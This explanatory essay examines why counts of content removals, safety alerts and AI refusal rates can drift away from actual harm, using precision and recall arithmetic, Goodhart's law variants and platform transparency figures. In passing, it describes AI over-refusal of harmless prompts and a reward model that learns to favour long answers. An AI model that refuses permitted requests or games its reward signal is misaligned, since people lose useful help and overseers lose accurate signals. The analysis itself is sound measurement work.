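# When Counts of Removals, Alerts and Refusals Stop Tracking Harm

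## What do counts of removals, alerts and refusals measure?

Online platforms and AI developers regularly publish figures on their safety actions, such as the number of posts removed, accounts banned and reports sent to the authorities, or the share of test prompts that an AI model refuses to answer. These are enforcement counts, meaning tallies of visible safety actions or shares calculated from them. Most readers want to know about the underlying harm, which is the injury or exposure to injury that the actions exist to reduce. Hardly anyone can observe that harm directly, so people use enforcement counts as a proxy, a measure that stands in for it.

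A proxy is useful as long as it changes with the thing it stands for. If an enforcement count can rise or fall while the harm stays the same, the two are decoupled, and a reader who takes a rising count as good or bad news may be wrong.

### Who publishes the counts, and for whom

TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, out of more than 42.2 billion published, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took down over 159 million scam ads in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The same source says that in the last quarter of 2025 Meta's platforms sent more than 2.6 million CyberTipline reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The AI developer Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes counts of its account bans,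 appeals, successful appeals, reports to NCMEC and government requests. Refusal rates usually appear when a new model is released, in the developer's safety documentation or in researchers' benchmark papers.

Volume counts come first because they are easy to produce. A moderation system already logs its decisions, so someone only has to add them up. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a Trust & Safety Professional Association guide by Harsha Bhatlapenumarthy and James Gresham, places such counts among the earliest metrics that moderation teams set up. It also says that a big removal figure is a simple way to persuade users, regulators and the public that the company is working hard. When Facebook released its first enforcement figures in 2018, its head of analytics, Alex Schultz, wrote in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?* that the company wanted feedback from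 scholars, policymakers and community groups.

Some of this reporting is now compulsory. The EU's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, requires online platforms to report on their moderation at least once a year, and every six months if they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Meta switched to half-yearly reports in 2026 to match that schedule, as it had announced in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

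### What goes into a removal count

Recall and precision describe how well a removal system works. Recall is the share of all posts breaking the platform's written rules that the system catches, counting even the posts nobody ever finds. If recall is low, a lot of bad material stays up. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke those rules, so a system with low precision takes down a lot of harmless material.

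Suppose users publish N posts and a share p of them are violating, which makes N·p violating posts. With recall r, the system catches N·p·r of these. It also removes some harmless posts by mistake, so the catches are only part of the total. If precision is q, they are a share q of all removals. Dividing by q gives the total, and subtracting the catches from N·p gives what the system missed:

removals = N·p·r / q

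violating posts left up = N·p·(1 − r)

The platform publishes the first quantity, but the reader cares much more about the second. Precision affects only the first, while a change in recall raises one and lowers the other. The table applies both formulas to N = 100 million posts.

| Situation | p | r | q | Removals | Harmless posts removed | Violating posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
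| Starting point | 1% | 50% | 90% | 555,556 | 55,556 | 500,000 |
| Twice as much violating content | 2% | 50% | 90% | 1,111,111 | 111,111 | 1,000,000 |
| Half the precision | 1% | 50% | 45% | 1,111,111 | 611,111 | 500,000 |
| Perfect recall | 1% | 100% | 90% | 1,111,111 | 111,111 | 0 |

In every row after the first, removals are twice the first row's total, up from 555,556 to 1,111,111. In one case, the platform has twice as much violating content as before and leaves twice as much of it up. In another, the only change is that the system removes more harmless posts. A company would like readers to assume the last row, but someone who sees only the removal totals cannot tell which of these happened.

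Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2024), give a real example in which all the quantities are known. They ran a crude filter of ten keywords over 1.7 million reader comments from news sites, 5.9% of which human annotators had labelled toxic. The filter removed about 57,000 comments, with a precision of 58% and a recall of 33%. The formula gives the same total (1.7 million × 0.059 × 0.33 / 0.58). It also gives about 67,000 toxic comments left up, more than the total number removed. The filter's accuracy, the share of all comments it classified correctly, was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have scored about 94%, because most comments are harmless. Platforms must report indicators of "accuracy" under the Digital Services Act, which doesn't define the word, and Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should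 read it as precision and recall.

Outsiders rarely have all the quantities. For TikTok, allAfrica reports the number of removals, the total number of videos and one figure that bears on precision, the roughly 6.3 million videos that TikTok reinstated after appeals. If those were its only mistaken removals, which is a generous assumption, TikTok removed some 182 million violating videos. About 20 million more stayed up if recall was 90%, and another 182 million did if recall was 50%. The published figures are consistent with either case. TikTok also says it removed 99.5% of the videos before any user reported them, but that share covers only videos it removed, so it doesn't show how many violating videos stayed up.

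Meta publishes more than most companies. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, and includes estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content. The report's overview gives no figure for recall, though Wei and colleagues speculate that large companies may compute one internally. Recall is missing for a practical reason, which is that reviewers can estimate precision by checking a random sample of what the system removed, but to estimate recall they have to search what it left up. If one visible post in a thousand is violating, a random sample of a thousand posts will contain about one violation.

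### Why real counts move

Each term in the formula can change in practice. Hate speech removals on Facebook doubled between the first and second quarters of 2020, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*, and on Instagram they rose from about 808,000 posts to 3.3 million. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, attributed the rise mainly to better automated detection, meaning higher recall. He may well have been right, but a wave of new hate speech would also have increased removals, and we can't tell from the removal figures alone which explanation is correct.

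Precision can change by accident. Meta disclosed that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled false positives, the harmless items that a system wrongly removes, for a very brief period. When precision is near 90%, doubling false positives increases the removal count by about a tenth, even though the system removes no more violating posts.

The category being counted can also change. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for January to June 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the next half-year, and the figure for the first half of 2026 was 11.4 million (Anthropic (2026)), a sixteenfold rise in a year. The first report described violations only of the company's Usage Policy, while the second added its terms of service and its rules on which regions it serves. The third report kept the second's wording, but the count rose almost eightfold, so the broader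 description cannot explain the whole increase. More users, more abuse, better detection and stricter enforcement of the regional rules are all possible explanations, and they have very different implications for harm.

The formulas for removals also apply to alerts and refusals. If a system with recall r and precision q scans N conversations, a share p of which involve abuse, it sends N·p·r/q alerts and misses N·p·(1 − r) abusive conversations. For refusals, N is the number of prompts and p is the share that are harmful. Low precision then means that the model is refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

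Even a perfect count of violating posts left up would not measure harm, because posts differ in reach and in their effect on people. Schultz expressed Facebook's idea of total impact as the number of views of violating content multiplied by the impact of each view. By that standard, a hateful post with a million views in ten minutes is far worse than one with ten views in half an hour, but each adds one to the removal count. Views are easy to count, but Schultz conceded that Facebook could not quantify the impact of each view. It could not determine, for example, how many views of a nude photograph equal one view of terrorist propaganda. Facebook instead ranked types of harm by severity, and he acknowledged that the ranking was partly subjective.

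### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

A separate body of thought deals with what happens when people try to make a count look good. Its best-known statement, Goodhart's law, began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted a target that would help them control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control something. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, traces the first reference to the law to his *Problems of Monetary Management*. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called it a "throwaway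 line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who worked on how governments evaluate their own programmes, reached a broader version in the same decade. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks Campbell probably reached it first. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, superiors judged police forces by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he had not committed. These confessions raised the solved-crime rate.

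The wording most people know came later than either. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In her next sentence, which Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* also quotes, she adds that the more people expect good examination results, the less those results help to tell candidates apart. Taken literally, Strathern's version is too strong. Goodhart claimed only a tendency, and a target can lose some of its value as a measure without losing all of it.

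### A poor proxy or a Goodhart effect?

The count in the removals table was a poor proxy from the start. It is ambiguous even though nobody in the table games anything or has a quota to meet, so not every misleading count is an example of Goodhart's law. A Goodhart effect occurs when the link between a proxy and its goal weakens *because* people use the proxy as a target. Manheim likewise treats choosing a metric close to the true goal and preventing gaming as distinct but related problems. The remedy for a poor proxy is to measure something closer to the harm. Where people are gaming a count, Manheim considers options such as keeping the metric secret, varying it at random or choosing it only after the work is done.

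To establish a Goodhart effect, one therefore has to show that the count used to track the harm more closely than it does now, and that the pressure weakened the link. Evidence that a count misleads doesn't prove either point. A bug or a new definition can also weaken the link.

Goodhart's own case came fairly close to meeting this standard. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 could have upset any monetary relationship, and many did break down, but by his account the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. The other measures served as a rough comparison group. But each bank had chosen the relationship that looked steadiest, and whatever looks best in a noisy record will tend to look more ordinary later, even if nobody targets it. That would explain why the chosen measures fell back towards the rest, but not why they would end up worse.

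Even a rough comparison of this kind is hard to make for enforcement counts. Facebook used its figures internally to gauge its own effectiveness before it released any of them. When it did release them, Schultz invited readers to judge how the company was doing. The public record starts on the day that public judging began, so it has no earlier period to compare with what came after.

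## Why does a count part from the harm when people are judged by it?

Pressure can separate a measure from its goal in more than one way, and writers in statistics, economics and sociology have modeled several. The models make different predictions, so researchers could tell them apart with the right data. They also imply different remedies.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, classify the failures as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial. In their basic model, someone cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M.

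The regressional variant needs nothing more than noise. Suppose M = G + X, where X is random error. Whatever scores very high on M probably has a high G, but it probably also had a lucky X, so the goal tends to be lower than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If G and X are independent, follow normal distributions (bell curves) and average zero, the expected goal for something that scored m is

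E[G | M = m] = m · V(G) / (V(G) + V(X))

where V stands for variance. Say a platform tests many candidate filters and scores each by how much harm it seems to prevent, compared with the average filter. True performance has a standard deviation of 10 points and the test error has one of 5, so the variances are 100 and 25 and the fraction is 0.8. A filter that scores 20 points above average is then probably about 16 points better. If the test error also had a standard deviation of 10, the expected advantage would be only 10 points. The top-scoring filter is still the best choice in both cases, but the platform will be disappointed if it takes the score at face value.

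In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If the two have covariance c, the expected goal among everything that scores above a high threshold m is roughly m · (V(G) + c) / (V(G) + V(X) + 2c). In the filter example, the fraction multiplying m falls from 0.80 to 0.73 if the error tends to raise the scores of better filters (c = 20). It rises to 0.94 if the error tends to raise the scores of worse filters (c = −20), because a filter then has to be really good to reach a high score.

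In the extremal variant, pushing a measure hard can carry it to levels where the old relationship never held. Suppose several models each receive the same 1,000 prompts, 50 of them harmful. Among models that refuse fewer than 50, a higher refusal rate may well go with less harm. But a model that refuses 200 must be refusing at least 150 harmless prompts, which prevents no harm. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. Sometimes the analyst fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to a curve that looked straight over the observed range. Other times the world or the measuring instrument works differently past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as the more frightening one because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

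Both of these can happen when someone only picks among existing options, but the causal variant requires an action that changes the number. Suppose platforms with more moderators remove more posts and also have less abuse, because moderators also warn users and ban repeat offenders. Removals are then a fair sign of a well-staffed platform. If a manager orders more removals without hiring anyone, and staff respond by, say, logging every copy of a spam message separately, the count goes up and nothing else changes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher altering pupils' grades.

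*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models, where developers train a second model to score the quality of their answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the scoring model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

In the adversarial variant, other people with their own goals make the count diverge from the harm. They may exploit a measure already in use. For instance, if a platform suspends accounts that attract many complaints, a group can file false complaints against a rival. Or the person in charge may create the problem by rewarding people for raising the measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed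 them. A moderation contractor who earns a fee per banned account has a similar reason to leave a spam network's sign-up route open and ban its accounts one by one. Campbell's example of police forces helped by burglars also fits this pattern.

The four variants often occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't feel like what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection seems right if the aim is to separate a poor proxy from a Goodhart effect. Regressional noise exists before anyone uses the measure, and picking the top scorer only exposes it. In the other three variants, pressure on the measure can break a link that used to hold.

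### When harder selection backfires

In the filter example, the conclusion that the top scorer is still the best choice depends on the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same equation, M = G + X, and for most of their results keep the gap X independent of the goal G. They ask whether a higher M still goes with a higher G among the options with the highest M. If the correlation among these options falls to about zero, further selection is useless, and they call this a weak Goodhart's law. If it turns negative, further selection does harm, and they call the law strong.

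Which of them applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how quickly very large gaps become rare. Suppose an option with goal g clears a high threshold m. Its gap must be at least m − g, so its average score is m plus the average amount by which gaps that large exceed m − g.

With a normal distribution, the overshoot shrinks as the required gap grows. A good option needs less luck than a bad one, so it overshoots by more and still tends to score higher. With an exponential distribution the overshoot is the same for both, and the score stops telling them apart. A power law allows far more extreme gaps, and under it the overshoot grows in proportion to the gap required. If the probability density of a gap of size x falls as x^(−β), then

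average score of options with goal g that clear m = m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

Let β be 5, let m be 4 and let goals run from 0 to 1. The best options need a gap of at least 3 to clear the threshold, and those that do score 5 on average. The worst options need a gap of at least 4, and those that clear the threshold score 5.33 on average. Above the threshold, a higher score is therefore a sign of a worse option.

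| Goal | Gap | Correlation among top scorers | Expected goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls towards zero, very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Zero beyond a certain point | Levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Approaches one | Keeps rising |

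Majka and El-Mhamdi call the first row "benign" because the goal keeps improving even as the correlation disappears. In the third row, extreme selection loses everything that moderate selection gained, but the result is no worse than a random pick. The result can be worse if the gap depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the thickest tails and the expected goal falls without limit.

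They also calculate that if a measure has correlation ρ with the goal and the gap between the two has a thick tail, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is nearly half of the options for a correlation of 0.9, and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal instead and the correlation is 0.99, they approximate the limit as roughly one option in 50 billion.

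So a high correlation in ordinary data isn't enough to justify aggressive selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this by simulating a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much past viewing shapes what a user wants next. Across random settings, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's satisfaction. But the setting with the highest measured score, about 61,000, had a true score of 986, while the best available setting had a true score of about 56,500. They regard the simulation as only suggestive.

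The theorem doesn't establish whether enforcement counts have thick-tailed gaps. That is an empirical question, but they plausibly do. One automated spam campaign can generate millions of removals of posts that hardly anyone would have seen, and a platform that ranked its teams by removals might rank the team that handled the campaign first.

### The work that a count leaves out

A count can also measure one part of a job accurately and leave out the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economics paper on pay and job design, takes its leading example from schools. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may teach the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

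The two-task version applies easily to moderation. A moderator spends t1 hours clearing obvious violations, which produces removals, and t2 hours on difficult cases such as coded threats, work the employer cannot measure. The employer sees a count x = t1 + noise and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of s per unit of x. Let C(t1, t2) be the moderator's cost of working, in money terms. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like to work up to a point, so the moderator will do some of each task even without a bonus.

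The moderator adds hours to each task until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it:

C1 = s

C2 = 0

C1 and C2 are the marginal costs of the two tasks. A higher bonus increases t1, the time spent on obvious violations. If the tasks draw on the same energy, this makes each hour on difficult cases more tiring, so C12, the effect of time on one task on the marginal cost of the other, is positive. To bring C2 back to zero, the moderator has to cut t2, the time spent on difficult cases, by C12/C22 hours for every hour added to t1, where C22 is the rate at which C2 rises with t2.

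For example, let C = ½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1t2 − 6t1 − 6t2. Without a bonus, the two conditions give four hours on each task. With a bonus of 3, they give eight hours on obvious violations and two on difficult cases. Suppose an hour on difficult cases prevents two units of harm and an hour on obvious violations prevents one. The moderator then prevents 4 + 8 = 12 units before the bonus and 8 + 4 = 12 after it, even though the removal count has doubled and the working day has grown from eight hours to ten.

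How large should the bonus be? Let B1 and B2 be the value of one more hour on each task. An extra hour of t1 brings in B1 but loses B2·C12/C22 through the neglected task. It costs the moderator s in effort, while the change in t2 costs nothing at the margin because C2 is zero. To obtain the extra hour, the employer must raise the bonus by C11 − C12²/C22, where C11 is the rate at which C1 rises with t1. A larger bonus also makes pay less predictable, and the employer has to compensate for that, at a rate that depends on the moderator's aversion to risk, a, and the variance of the noise, v. Setting the gain equal to these costs gives

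B1 − B2·C12/C22 = s + s·a·v·(C11 − C12²/C22)

and therefore

s = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + a·v·(C11 − C12²/C22))

In the example, the numerator is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so the best bonus is zero. If difficult cases were worth more, the best bonus would be negative, meaning a penalty for removals.

In the extreme case, the moderator cares only about the total hours worked, not how they are divided between tasks. C1 then always equals C2, and the two conditions can hold together only if s is zero. Any bonus, however small, makes the moderator drop the difficult cases. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of performance. The result does not depend on the noise v, so a more accurate removal count would not help. Dividing the work differently might help, for example by giving the obvious violations to one team on a bonus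 and the difficult cases to another on a salary.

Their paper is theoretical, but it is supported by facts such as the rarity of piece rates in manufacturing. English hospitals provide a closer parallel to safety work. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) draws on earlier research into waiting-time targets for emergency departments in the 2000s. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room, where waiting times were being measured.

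### Crying wolf

The value of an alert or report depends on what the recipient can learn from it. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled the reports that banks send to the authorities about suspected money laundering. A bank pays a fine if prosecutors prove laundering in a transaction it did not report, but pays only the cost of writing the report if it reports an innocent customer.

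In the model, the bank first decides whether to pay for screening a transaction. Screening gives the bank a high or low level of suspicion, which is usually right but never certain. The bank then reports the transaction or stays silent. The authorities see only whether the bank reported it, not how suspicious the bank was, and use that to decide how hard to investigate.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and screening is right 90% of the time. It flags 180 as suspicious, of which 90 are laundering, and passes 820, of which 10 are laundering. If the bank reports only the 180, half of its reports are correct. Say the authorities then find it worthwhile to investigate hard enough to uncover the truth in 82% of reported transactions and 2% of the others. They prosecute about 74 launderers.

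When a transaction looks innocent, the chance that it is laundering is 10 in 820, about 1.2%, and the chance that the authorities would discover this is 2%. If a report costs $50 to write, not reporting is cheaper for the bank when the fine is below $205,000. Above that, reporting is cheaper, so the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. A fine can also be too small to make screening worthwhile. If screening costs $9 per transaction, the bank won't screen unless the fine is at least $10,000.

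Once the bank reports everything, the authorities learn nothing from a report beyond what they already knew, that one transaction in ten is laundering. With the same costs as before, they now find it worthwhile to uncover the truth in only about 16% of transactions. Prosecutions drop from 74 to 16, the same number as with no reports at all. Prosecutions therefore rise and then fall back as the fine increases. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates bring in less revenue.

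The obvious remedy is to lower the fine to the useful range. Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee per report to discourage needless ones. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee only has to influence each decision to report. Another option is a safe harbour, a period in which banks with good reporting records face no fines. Takáts also finds, counterintuitively, that fines should *fall* when laundering becomes more harmful. The authorities then investigate more, which raises the chance of a fine, so a smaller fine is enough to motivate the bank.

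The argument applies to any platform that can be penalized for missing abuse but not for raising false alarms. But it depends on the reports being crude. If a bank could pass on a trustworthy suspicion score with each report, the authorities could start with the highest scores, and mass reporting would do much less damage.

Takáts cites evidence from the United States. Fines for missed reports grew steeply, and the number of reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Officials complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they looked suspicious. These trends fit the model, but prosecutors' priorities may also have changed after the attacks of September 2001, and we can't distinguish the two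 explanations using national totals.

Better-controlled evidence from Italy is less gloomy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the change at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is evidence against the idea that pressure always dilutes reports, but it doesn't refute Takáts, whose model also predicts better reporting as long as the pressure stays below the upper limit.

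### Procedures for show

All the mechanisms so far depend on the count influencing somebody's work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) describe organisations in which it hardly does. They argue that organisations need legitimacy as well as efficiency. Laws, professions and public opinion establish what a responsible organisation looks like, and one that lacks the expected departments and programmes may seem negligent, so organisations adopt them whether or not they work. No Smoking signs protect a company from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces them, and economic forecasts that no one reads can still reassure investors.

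These visible procedures often fit badly with the practical work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations therefore separate the two, which they call decoupling, because enforcing the procedures strictly would disrupt the work and put the inconsistencies on record. Staff do the job informally while the official structure stays in place for outsiders to see. Goals become vague or shift from results to activities, so a hospital aims to treat patients rather than cure them. Managers avoid collecting data on effectiveness, and they minimise inspection or turn it into a ritual. Outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies often go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is easier than checking.

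A platform might likewise set up a safety department, an appeals process and a half-yearly report because advertisers and regulators expect them, while the engineers who decide what users see keep working as before. The removal count could then rise or fall for years regardless of how much harm occurs. This could happen without anyone gaming the count, and a better formula for it would not help.

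Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud. People inside such organisations usually act in good faith, and the arrangement may even benefit them in the long run. Meyer and Rowan argue from examples and propose hypotheses for others to test, so their paper gives a reason to suspect decoupling in a particular company but no evidence of it.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | What would show it in data |
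|---|---|
| Regressional | On an independent check, top scorers fall back towards the average, even if they knew nothing of the measure |
| Extremal | Count and harm track each other over the old range and part company beyond it |
| Causal | Harm is lower where the count is naturally high, but does not fall when a manager raises the count by order |
| Adversarial | Behaviour changes when people learn of the measure, and results bunch just past the target |
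| Thick-tailed gap | The very highest scorers do worse on an independent check than moderately high ones |
| Multitask | Counted work rises and uncounted work falls, mainly where pay depends on the count |
| Crying wolf | Reports multiply after fines go up, while successful cases stay flat or fall |
| Organisational decoupling | Procedures spread whatever their effect, and staff decide as before when the figures change |

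Most of these tests need a second measure of harm that does not come from the people under pressure. In the English hospitals, official figures showed that 90% of emergency patients saw a doctor or nurse within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had. Thomas and Uminsky list tricks such as keeping patients waiting in ambulances or putting stretchers in hallways and calling them beds. The 21-point difference is strong evidence that the official figure was misleading, but not that the target was the cause, since patients and hospitals may have timed the wait differently even before the target existed.

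A falling share of useful reports does not by itself establish crying wolf, because any system that lowers its threshold to miss fewer cases will also raise more false alarms. In the banking example, reporting everything does bring in the ten launderers the bank would otherwise have missed. The damage shows up only in the number of successful prosecutions.

Bunching can mislead in the other direction, by making a target look easy to hit but hard to beat. Thomas and Uminsky mention Soviet factory managers who made sure to produce 105% of the plan but never 125%, presumably because a large surplus would have raised the next target.

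The same models imply that a proxy can stay useful after it becomes a target. A bonus for counted work does no harm if that work makes the uncounted work easier, because C12 is then negative and the bonus increases both kinds of work. Routine removals might have this effect by teaching moderators the slang they need to recognize coded threats. Reports stay informative if there is a charge for needless ones and a moderate fine for missed ones.

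Selecting on a measure is safest when extreme values are more common in the goal than in the measure's errors. Harm may meet this condition, since a few posts reach enormous audiences and probably do much of the damage. A measure that follows audience size with modest errors could therefore keep tracking harm even under strong selection. A removal count lacks this protection because it ignores reach.

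Whether outsiders can inspect the work also matters. Meyer and Rowan expect procedures to stay close to the work where customers can easily judge the product. They contrast schooling with cars, which buyers and governments can examine one by one. Content moderation is more like schooling, because outsiders can rarely examine what a platform left up.

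## Do more removals mean that users see less harmful content?

Platforms publish a proactive rate, the share of acted-on items that they found before any user reported them. This figure seems to describe what they leave up. Meta publishes one for each policy area, next to the number of items it acted on. In the first half of 2026, Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child exploitation and found over 97% of them itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child abuse content in H1'26* (2026). Malinga's *TikTok SA cracks down on harmful content* (2026) reported a rate of 99.9% for TikTok in South Africa in the last quarter of 2025, on 1.13 million removed videos.

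It is tempting to read the TikTok figure as a success rate, as if the company had caught 999 of every 1,000 bad videos. A small calculation shows why that is wrong. Let V be the number of violating posts, A the number that the platform finds and removes by itself, and U the number that it removes after a user report. Then

proactive rate = A / (A + U)

recall = (A + U) / V

Suppose V is 1,000,000, A is 47,500 and U is 2,500. The proactive rate is 95% and recall is 5%. The 950,000 posts that nobody caught are in neither A nor U, so the proactive rate would still be 95% if there were ten million of them.

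The proactive rate can also rise because the platform got worse. If this platform stopped acting on user reports, U would drop to zero and the proactive rate would reach 100%, while recall would fall to 4.75%. TikTok's 99.9% rate implies that user reports led to only about 1,100 removals in South Africa in three months. The automated systems may have left users with little to report, or TikTok may have rejected most of what they reported.

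The proactive rate measures how far a platform depends on its users to find violations. That matters to the people who would otherwise have to see a post and report it. But users may still have seen a post that was removed before anyone reported it, since most people who see a hateful post probably don't report it.

### Facebook's internal estimates

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents to US regulators, Congress and the press. In one of them, staff estimated that Facebook might be acting on as little as 3–5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of content that broke its rules on violence and incitement. Facebook's published proactive rate for hate speech at the time was about 97%.

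Both figures can be true. If recall was 4% and the proactive rate was 97%, Facebook found 3.9% of the hate speech by itself, user reports added 0.1%, and 96% stayed up. The internal figure is an estimate, though, and "as little as" suggests the low end of a range. It is also unclear whether the percentage is a share of hateful items, as the document's wording suggests, or a share of the views that hate speech received, as The Wall Street Journal described it.

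Facebook's Guy Rosen replied in October 2021 that removals were the wrong thing to look at and that prevalence was a better measure. Hate speech made up about 0.05% of views, or five in every 10,000, and that share had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. Rosen also pointed out that Facebook reduces the distribution of some posts that it isn't sure enough to remove, which a removal count leaves out.

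The company had made a similar case before the leak. Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to air pollution measurements, in which regulators look at how much of the air is nitrogen dioxide.

The reply is right that views matter more than removals, but it doesn't address the leaked estimate. Prevalence is the share of what people view that is hate speech, so a platform full of holiday photographs would have a low prevalence even if it removed nothing. The reply also gives no reason to trust the 97%. That figure is calculated only from removals, so if removals are the wrong measure of progress, it is too.

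The way the proactive rate is defined makes it a poor proxy for recall, and this would be true even if nobody had ever judged Facebook by it. The leaked estimates are therefore not evidence of a Goodhart effect.

### How much of a post's audience does a removal prevent?

If views are what matter, the value of a removal depends on how many views were still to come. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, tried to measure this on Facebook, using engagement such as likes, shares and comments in place of views. They call their metric prevented dissemination. For the posts that were taken down, it is

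(predicted final engagement − engagement before removal) / predicted final engagement

The researchers followed more than 2.6 million public posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in American English, Ukrainian and Russian between June 17 and August 1, 2023. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), they checked the English posts every six hours and the less numerous Ukrainian and Russian posts every two hours. Each time, they recorded how much engagement a post had gained and whether it was still up, so they could date each removal to within a few hours. They used these records to build a machine-learning model that predicts how much engagement a post will go on to attract. Its predictions estimate how much engagement removed posts would have gained if they had stayed up.

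Removals were rare. The researchers saw 0.7% of English posts disappear (12,864), along with 0.2% of Ukrainian posts (1,071) and 0.5% of Russian posts (2,223). These removals prevented only 24–30% of the posts' predicted engagement, because most of it had happened before the posts came down.

The reason is that posts get most of their engagement quickly. The median post took three hours to reach half of its engagement, and posts gained 83.5% of their engagement in the first 48 hours. Laura Edelson, who led the work, sees the problem as a mismatch between a fast feed algorithm and slow moderation, which either a slower feed or faster moderation could fix.

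Engagement was also very unequal, with the top 1% of posts receiving 58% of it in English, 57% in Russian and 45% in Ukrainian. A platform can therefore report many removals that have little effect on what people see. For example, it might remove nine spam posts immediately, each with a predicted engagement of 100, and one popular post that has already collected 9,000 of its predicted 10,000. Nine of the ten removals were instant, but together the ten prevented only 1,900 of 10,900 predicted engagements, or 17%.

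*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), an earlier study of American news sources, found a similar result. It covers posts from 2,551 publishers and "influencers" around the time of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. It uses data collected for another purpose and infers removals from daily observations of which posts were still active. The median removal came after 21 hours. Before they were removed, 3,843 posts had gathered 3.8 million engagements, an average of nearly 1,000 each. Removal prevented 21.2% of the posts' predicted total engagement. These figures changed little until six days after the attack, by which time two changes to moderation had been announced.

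Removal after 21 hours would count as a success by the standards of many transparency reports. TikTok, for example, reported that 98.4% of the South African videos it removed came down within 24 hours. A day could be fast enough if TikTok videos gain their audience more slowly than Facebook posts do, but we can't tell that from the 24-hour figure alone.

The 24–30% figure may not hold for Facebook as a whole. Posts by ordinary users may spread more slowly than those from news and entertainment pages, which have followers waiting for them. The sample also excluded comments and private groups, where much abuse takes place. The researchers did not determine why each post came down, and Edelson notes that most of the removed posts were some kind of spam, so we can learn little from the result about how quickly Facebook removed threats or hate speech.

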